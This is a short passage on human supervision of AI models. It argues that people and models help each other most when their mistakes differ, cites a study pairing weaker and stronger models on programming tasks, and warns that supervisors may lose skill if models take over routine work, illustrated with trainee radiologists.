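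A model can be worth using if it is safer than the alternative, even if it is not safe in every unforeseen situation. A person and a model may do better together than either would alone if they make different mistakes, but they gain little where both are wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* paired a weaker model with a stronger one on real programming tasks. The stronger model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the weaker one had failed, and both failed the other 43. A human supervisor may likewise be unable to help in a situation they have never encountered.

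Supervision also depends on people continuing to learn the work. People acquire a feel for what is normal by doing routine jobs for years, and employers are most likely to give those jobs to a model. If trainees no longer do them, the next generation of supervisors may have the authority to stop a model without knowing when they should. A hospital could guard against this by having trainee radiologists read some scans before seeing the model's output, even where the model is more accurate and this takes longer.
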